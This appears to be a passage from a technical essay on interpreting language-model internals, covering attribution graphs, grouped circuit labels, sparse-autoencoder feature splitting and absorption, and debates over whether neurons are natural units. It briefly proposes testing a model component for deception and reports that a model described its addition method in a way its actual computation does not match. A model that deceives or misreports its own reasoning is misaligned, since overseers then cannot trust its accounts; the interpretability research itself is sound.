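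A similar experiment on deception would remove the candidate part and check whether the model gives fewer misleading answers when it has a reason to mislead. It would also check that the model can still recite an actor's lines, write fiction and make a sarcastic remark. If the model lost those abilities too, "non-literal speech" would be a better name for the part.

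## What is lost when circuit parts are grouped under one name

A circuit description leaves out much more detail than a label on one feature or probe, because researchers also decide which parts to show, merge many of them into groups and often sum up the whole diagram in a phrase. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the phrase is "two-step reasoning". Lindsey and colleagues support it with a graph and several tests, which also let readers see what the phrase leaves out.

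### From active features to a phrase

Besides attention, a language model has blocks of neurons called MLPs, which process the information at each token. To make attribution graphs, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues then follow these steps for each prompt:

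1. Record which features are active, usually around a hundred per token, and add "error nodes" for the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs.
2. Hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
3. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.
4. Label the remaining features, using the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to.
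5. Merge features with similar roles into supernodes, and draw one box for each.

The contribution of feature s to feature t in step 2 is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is its effect on t per unit of activation for this prompt. With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up.

Each step in building the graph loses detail. Error nodes stand for the computation that the transcoder features miss. Nobody can label them, and the errors can be large. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the features without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

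A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so much of the final diagram's simplicity comes from grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that in 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, human annotators sorted an average of 34 features per graph into about seven groups.

Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever shared property matters for their claim. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The label is misleading about that feature in general but reasonable for this prompt, which doesn't mention synergy.

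### What "two-step reasoning" leaves out

The "Texas" group for the Dallas prompt also hides differences among its features. One is active on text about Texas law and government. Lindsey and colleagues consider its legal side largely irrelevant to naming Austin, but say it could matter in other prompts.

The researchers chose the labels and groups first, then tested them by suppressing one group at a time. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". The two groups therefore supply different information, which matches their labels.

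In a more demanding test, the researchers took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the "Texas" group identifies a particular state, because a label such as "somewhere in the United States" would not have predicted that answer. Some other replacements, all with places that are not US states, worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly, so the circuit may be better suited to states than to places in general.

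But the phrase "two-step reasoning" describes only part of the circuit. The model also takes a shortcut, in which the "Dallas" features promote "Austin" without going through "Texas". Another feature, late in the model, makes "Austin" less likely when it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

The graph also can't show why the model attends where it does. This was a serious gap in another of their examples, in which the model had to give the opposite of "small". The "antonym" features seemed to influence the answer mainly by changing where the model attended, which the method can't trace. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach. They also found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are not typical.

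Whether these omissions matter depends on the question. A reader can learn whether the model represents Texas on the way to the answer without knowing about the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". But someone who wants the model to forget the link between Dallas and Austin needs to know about that path, because the "Dallas" features could still promote "Austin" after the "Texas" features had been removed.

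### How the model adds 36 and 59

The summary "adds two numbers" correctly describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku does with "36+59=", but leaves out the steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately, then combines them.

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | near 36, near 60 | "about 36 plus about 60" | the sum is near 92 |
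| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | "6 plus 9" | the sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. This account leaves out another path, of medium precision, that appears in the full diagram. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

The features for intermediate steps, such as "6 plus 9", work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. The input to a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a sum of one term for each number:

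$$f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$$

It follows that

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3) = f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

In this kind of network, a feature is active when its input is positive, and that input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. A feature that responds whenever the sum is 5 would have positive inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so at least one of the other two inputs would also be positive, and the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't go from the two numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step. The label "adds two numbers" leaves out an intermediate stage that the network needs.

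The detailed account also predicts particular errors. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened while most of the path for rough size remained. The model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 the same reasoning would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

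The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. "6 plus 9" is therefore a good name for the feature, whereas "arithmetic problems" would exclude cases like this citation and omit which digits the feature adds.

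The label "two-step reasoning" leaves out a shortcut, but the swap with California could have shown that the label was wrong. "Adds two numbers" would be true of any method the model used, as long as it gave the right answer.

### When language models do the grouping

Labelling and grouping the features in a single attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini did this for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on a large one. It described each feature using five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then grouped the descriptions.

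The method worked well on prompts about capitals. In 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made that answer more likely.

On about 200 addition problems, however, the method missed the structure entirely. A judge classified 65% of the 1,885 group names as describing items in the prompt, such as a plus sign, and another 29% as describing a number to be output. Only 12 names mentioned any arithmetic mechanism. Yet the groups scored well on the usual kinds of test:

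| Test | Human groups, 15 mixed prompts | Automated groups, 20 addition prompts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one feature in ten that belongs to the group | 67% | 87% | 10% |
| Pick the five texts in ten that activate the group's features | 82% | 70% | 50% |

The wrong options in both tests come from features that the method didn't put in any group. A group called "digits" passes if its features look more like digits than the ungrouped features do. The tests don't measure whether the name describes what the features do with the digits, or whether the group mixes the path for rough size with the path for the last digit.

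Grouping may not be the main cause of the loss. Ameisen and colleagues labelled their addition features using plots of each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Five ordinary texts are unlikely to reveal a pattern such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", so that detail was probably missing before GPT-5 mini grouped anything. The automated study also used Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and whose features may not separate the paths as cleanly.

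The way GPT-5 mini groups features makes the graphs easier to read, but it also makes them likely to resemble the explanation a reader already expected. GPT-5 mini is instructed to produce a coherent graph that highlights the meaning of the prompt, and its instructions include the model's most likely answers. Features that don't fit go into a category called "Ungrouped", which held about 40% of the features on the capitals prompts.

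Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, avoid some of these problems by grouping neurons before anyone describes them. They record which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which possible next words it promotes or suppresses. For two neurons, let α be the similarity of their inputs and β the similarity of their effects, with negative values counted as zero. The overall similarity for a prompt is the harmonic mean:

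$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Texas", so α is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" while the other suppresses it, so β is 0. The ordinary average of α and β would be 0.45, but their harmonic mean is 0, which keeps the neurons apart. When the researchers divided the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

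The groups were not very distinct, though. They scored 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated groups are, and 0.19 when the researchers asked for 64 groups. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups. So the boundaries between supernodes seem to depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the model.

Arora and colleagues also tested labels for eight groups in the capitals circuit by asking a language model to predict each group's behaviour from its description. Predictions from human descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78 with what drove the groups and 0.65 with their effects on the output. Machine-written descriptions scored 0.77 and 0.81. For "say a capital", the correlation with the effects was 0.52 with the human description and 0.73 with the machine's. The machine-written descriptions had an advantage because the researchers kept the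 best-scoring of several attempts. Some of the intuitive names in the Dallas example predicted their groups' effects very well, and others only moderately well. For "Texas", the correlation with the effects was 0.95 with the human description and almost 1 with the machine's, but for "say Austin" it was 0.60 with either.

### A general name and a specific one

Cases where two names lead to different predictions are as useful for testing circuit parts as for testing probes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) provides an early example in its study of induction, in which a model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has already appeared, the model may predict "board" the next time it reads "black".

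In a small two-layer model, researchers found a feature that predicts "board". Its general label described a text pattern in which a token is followed by "board" and then appears again later. The researchers wrote a program to find this pattern. Nearly all the feature's stronger activations matched it, but in 68 places in a million tokens, the pattern was present and the feature was inactive.

The researchers checked all 68 exceptions by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text gave the model a stronger reason to repeat a different word. The label "an earlier token that was followed by *board*" implies that the feature should be active in all 68, while the more specific label "*board* is likely to come next because of an earlier pattern" implies that it should not. The specific label did better, but the researchers had already seen these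 exceptions, so new text would be a fairer test.

Kissane and colleagues found a similar difference between whole attention heads, the units that carry out attention. GPT-2 Small has several "induction heads", and their shared name made them look more redundant than they were. Researchers had wondered why the model needed so many heads that seemed to do the same thing. The features suggested that some mainly continue long repeated passages while others need only a short match, and further analysis confirmed this.

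### Do the labels pick out the right parts to edit?

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests whether labels on SAE features match the features' causal roles. It uses a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model's circuit for this task depends on who the recipient is, which name is repeated and which name comes first.

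The researchers first made reference features using their knowledge of the task. The feature for the recipient Mary is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

The recipient was changed from Mary to Alex by subtracting the feature for Mary from the activation and adding the one for Alex. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when the activation was replaced with one from a real prompt about Alex.

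They then tried to make the same edits by removing one SAE feature and adding another, choosing the features in one of two ways. In the first, they ignored the labels and picked the features that brought the activation closest to the target. In the second, they used the labels, removing the feature that best matched "the recipient is Mary" and adding the one that best matched "the recipient is Alex". They also measured the size of each edit, because a feature that stood for a whole sentence could succeed by overwriting everything.

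SAEs of an older design did markedly worse than the reference features. Changing more features at once hardly helped, so the problem was not just that each concept was spread over a few features. Two newer designs were competitive with the reference features, especially when the researchers ignored the labels. Many SAE features also had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8. So a label can describe a feature's activity well without identifying the best feature to edit, though how much this matters depends on the SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded in an earlier version of their paper that SAEs fell short of the reference features.

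The better results came from SAEs the researchers trained on sentences from this task. Older-style SAEs trained on general text did even worse at these edits. The task's sentences all followed a few templates, and the researchers knew in advance which concepts to look for. Someone naming the parts of an unfamiliar circuit usually has neither advantage.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

When a circuit description passes its tests, a different one might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list the possible descriptions. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking whether only the first or only the second is true.

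| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every sub-network by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a sub-network as a logical operation consistent with its activations. The 85 sub-networks had 45,543 complete interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

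They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Interchange interventions gave perfect results for 159 different matches between neurons and intermediate values, including some for each algorithm. The kind of causal test used to support circuit descriptions therefore couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

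As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These networks are very different from language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out a description. When the researchers trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of descriptions fell, at least up to four operations. A language model does many things with the same weights, which might reduce the number further. Some of the 85 circuits may also be redundant, because a network with spare neurons can contain several sub-networks that could each compute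 XOR alone. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

According to the paper, a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants one could choose the simplest circuit, but in these experiments simplicity did not narrow the descriptions to one. It would also be odd to reject a completely different account because it used one more neuron.

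A better defence of coarse names is that rival circuit diagrams may agree at a higher level. Many diagrams for the Dallas prompt could differ in which features carry "Texas" and still all go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. That summary would then be better supported than any single diagram, because it leaves out the details on which they disagree.

This defence works only if the competing descriptions agree. "Computes XOR" is true of every description in the experiment, but it only restates the task. "Checks whether both inputs are true" describes a mechanism, but only one of the two methods in the table uses it. The most useful summary would be the most specific one that is true of every description not ruled out.

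Researchers cannot list every possible circuit in a language model, but they can analyse the same prompt in different ways. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* does this for Gemma 2 2B, using both transcoder features and the model's own neurons. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, a "Vermont" group appears in the graph of transcoder features but not in the graph of neurons. The automated method placed only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features, so it may have failed to recognise neurons that carry "Vermont". Until someone checks, the label "two-step reasoning" is less secure for that prompt than either graph alone would suggest.

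### When is a grouping harmless?

A diagram represents a whole group by one box and one arrow to each later part. The real effect of the group on a later feature t is the sum of its members' contributions:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_i a_i\,w_{i\to t}$$

A group's single arrow loses no information if its members all have the same effect per unit of activation, or if their activations always rise and fall together. Suppose a "Texas" group contains one feature for the place and another for Texas law, each with an activation of 4. The table uses invented numbers to compare a group whose members have different effects on "say Austin" with one whose members have the same effect.

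| Change | Place | Law | Total activation | Effect with weights 0.5 and 0.1 | Effect with both weights 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Halve both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Remove the law feature | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Remove the place feature | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The two groups look identical on the original prompt and when a researcher halves both features. They look different only when the researcher changes one feature at a time. Swapping Texas for California changed whole groups at once, so it supports the name "Texas" but doesn't show that the features in the group are interchangeable.

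A direct test would therefore suppress different members of a group, reducing the total activation by the same amount each time, and compare the effects on later groups and on the answer. The researcher could repeat this with random groups of the same size from the same graph as a comparison. The test should also let attention change freely. Ameisen and colleagues held it fixed in their interventions, which would hide any difference in how the members direct attention.

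The test needs more than one prompt, because features that act alike in one sentence may act differently in another. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "4 + 5" normally push the model to say "9", but in "(4 + 5) * 3" they also help it use 9 as a step towards 27. The label "say 9" would be adequate for the first kind of prompt but misleading for the second. The online post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes finding such differences systematically by running related prompts with varied contexts and comparing when each feature is active.

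Suitable prompts for the "Texas" group would include prompts about Texan courts and cities, and more questions about capitals. If, on every question about capitals, removing the law feature had about the same effect as removing an equal amount of the place feature, one name would be enough to explain those answers. If the effects differed on the prompts about courts, the group would need at least two names to explain the answers to those prompts.

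## Do models have parts of a fixed size to name?

Asking whether the "Texas" group needs one name or two assumes that the features inside it are the right things to count. Researchers disagree about whether they are. If a network has parts that exist however it is divided up, a label is too coarse when it covers several of them. If the parts depend on the tool a researcher used to divide up the network, the right level of detail does too, so a label that is exact for one dictionary may be too coarse for another.

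In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of parts canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no part divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

### What changes when the dictionary grows

A researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE before training it. In a larger SAE, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. An early example was a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

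Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, because anyone can check which words such a feature should cover. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, two features split the label "starts with L" between them, one covering capitals and the other lower case. To find splits automatically, the researchers trained a probe on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active features per token.

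Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, since both halves are easy to recognise. But it means the right label depends on the dictionary, because "starts with L" is exact for the undivided feature and too broad for either half.

### The feature that skips "short"

A more serious fault appears when one concept always comes with another. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most of these words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activations. The SAE had a separate feature for "short" that had taken over the information about its first letter, which the researchers call absorption.

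The cause is the penalty that keeps feature values small. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, **v**ₛ and **v**ₜ, and adds them together on the word "short". An SAE can rebuild the sum in two ways:

$$1\cdot\mathbf{v}_s + 1\cdot\mathbf{v}_t \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}_s+\mathbf{v}_t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The left side uses two features with a total value of 2. The right side uses one feature, which points between the two directions, with a value of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. This works because "short" never appears without its S, so the SAE never needs a feature for "short" alone. The general feature can then stay inactive on that word.

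Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

The researchers also checked that the "short" feature supplied the letter S in Gemma. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the main feature's was, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect.

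Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some trained for the study on Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it covers only cases where the main features are silent and one other feature has by far the largest effect. It also leaves out layers after 17, where the model has already moved information about the letter to another token.

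Absorption makes a label too broad in a way that is hard to correct. The accurate label would be "starts with S, except *short* and any other words that have their own features", and nobody would infer that from the top-activating examples. Absorption may also explain why some of the features Tian and colleagues tested did not activate on texts like their own examples. Like absorption, that problem was worse in larger dictionaries.

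Whether a label is too broad or too narrow depends on how sparse the SAE is. In sparse SAEs, the first-letter features tended to miss words they should have covered, so "starts with S" was too broad. In less sparse ones, the features tended to be active on other words as well, so the same label was too narrow.

Researchers have since reduced the problem. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. The features in these SAEs form nested groups, and training requires the smallest group to reconstruct the activations alone, then the two smallest together, and so on. A general feature in the smallest group has to cover "short" itself, because that group's reconstruction would contain an error if only a more specific feature outside the group covered the word.

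Absorption is good evidence against treating SAE features as natural parts, but weak evidence that models have no natural parts. The simulation had four real parts by design, and the SAE still divided them wrongly.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested the other two conditions, completeness and atomicity, by comparing SAEs of different sizes. To test completeness, they used stitching, which adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

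Trying every combination would have taken too much compute, so for GPT-2 Small they counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE of 768 features. One of the new features was active on "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. So a larger SAE adds information as well as splitting up what the smaller one already captured. Their eight SAEs for GPT-2 went up to 98,304 features, and the error was still falling at the largest size.

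Other features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. For example, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a large one has nine, one for each pair, such as "blue square". The large dictionary then needs only one active feature for each object instead of two. Its labels are more specific, but "blue square" identifies the parts less clearly than "blue" and "square" do.

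Leask and colleagues tested whether features were combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrote each of 49,152 GPT-2 features as a sum of about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system divided into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right feature out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

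That test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random features and a rough match of topic would often be enough. The parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the "Einstein" feature may be missing from its list of parts. The meta-SAE is itself a dictionary of a size the researchers chose, with its own sparsity penalty, so there is no more reason to consider its parts atomic than the features they came from.

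Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Grindrod does not rely on the result because it is preliminary, and describes it as based on two SAEs. The stitching actually used ten, but they came from only two language models, and all were smaller than the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

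### The case for neurons

One advantage of treating neurons as a model's natural parts is that the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so nobody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Researchers turned to SAEs mainly because each neuron seemed to do several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a misreading.

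Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence. One of its best-known neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. When Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

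A neuron in a language model can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Cammarata's rough estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

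The essay also explains why one job can look like several. A neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that its percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. It has one job if "the Titanic and things like it" is an acceptable label, and three if it isn't. Counting a neuron's jobs is close to circular as a test of coarseness, because almost any neuron has one job if its description is broad enough.

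### Counting a neuron's modes

The companion paper from November partly avoids this difficulty by defining a neuron's roles through circuits instead of words. Tigges and colleagues traced small circuits around each neuron in different contexts, then clustered the circuits into groups called modes. Two texts on unrelated subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed dividing neurons by the circuits they take part in.

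The paper reports that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for far more of the effect than the others. This is a measurement, but it is more modest than the essay's 90%, and it applies best to strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its range, and setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the model's specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

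The paper's descriptions predicted when neurons are active and also helped a language model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such texts are hard to write from a label that is far too broad. But a label could pass this test by including the neuron's strongest trigger, even if it also covered many texts that leave the neuron inactive.

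Clustering still requires a choice of scale, because someone has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. With a loose enough threshold, almost anything would have a single mode. The paper therefore needs its baseline of random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons that don't function as units in the network. Neurons are better candidates for natural parts than random directions only if they have clearly fewer modes under the same settings and each mode is as easy to describe.

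Several other results from 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs. The Anthropic Fellows study by Shone and Dunlap found few neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once.

### Objections to the neuron results

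The first reactions to the essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes enthusiastic researchers but reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Both comments came before the paper, so they don't address its measurements.

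In a later critique, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and so ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the four families of ordinary models, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

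| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Naming the neurons is only a start, because nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Researchers would have to group the neurons, and they would again face the choices about supernodes. These figures are not evidence that any single neuron is hard to name.

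Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. A neuron in one of these blocks may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other mixture-of-experts models, where sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They haven't yet run this check on Goodfire's model and say the result may not carry over. They also found that Goodfire's test left one block untouched, and that counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

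A neuron may not be the smallest unit, either. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$$

Here g is the gate, u is the other input, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Since SiLU(g) has the same sign as g, the activation is positive when g and u are both positive or both negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for examining such neurons, reports that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Counting only the positive and negative poles of the activation would merge these combinations in pairs. Negative gates usually produce small activations, so the merging may rarely matter, but it means that even neurons have no obvious number of parts.

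Cammarata found that among image models that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model had a neuron for each kind. If this holds generally, parts have a natural size within a model but not across models, so the label "cars" could be exactly right for a neuron in the smaller model and far too broad for one in the larger model.

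### When no existing word fits

Even if models have natural parts, people may not have words for them. "Detects *iy*, *diy* and *do it yourself*" is an accurate description of a neuron, but English has no term for what the three have in common. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that an existing word will therefore usually cover too much or too little of a machine's concept. They propose inventing new words.

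Hewitt and colleagues base their reasoning about coarseness on how ordinary words stay in use. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use again, and a word like "thing" is too general to be informative. A new word for a machine's concept would be subject to the same two limits. Hewitt and colleagues accept that there is no single right level of abstraction, which puts them closer to the purpose-based view than to the search for natural parts.

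A new word could also keep readers from assuming too much about a part. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest a name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet described.

The best evidence for concepts we have no words for comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Four top grandmasters were unfamiliar with these concepts but were able to learn them when taught.

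Hewitt and colleagues' own experiments support a narrower claim. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a Gemma model and trained only that word's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, it behaved as before whenever the word was absent. They tried three words:

- **Length:** the unmodified model never met a request for a reply of several hundred words on the test instructions. With the new word in place of "ensure", it often did.
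- **Diversity:** when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the unmodified model nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
- **Quality:** the researchers trained a word for replies that the model itself scored highly. Asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, it wrote an effusive one. Asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

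The first two words teach the model a human concept. Only the third teaches people a concept from the model, and they learn what it means by reading replies and describing them in ordinary English. None of the words names a neuron or a feature. So the experiments show that a new word can control behaviour, but they don't show that existing words fail to describe a model's parts.

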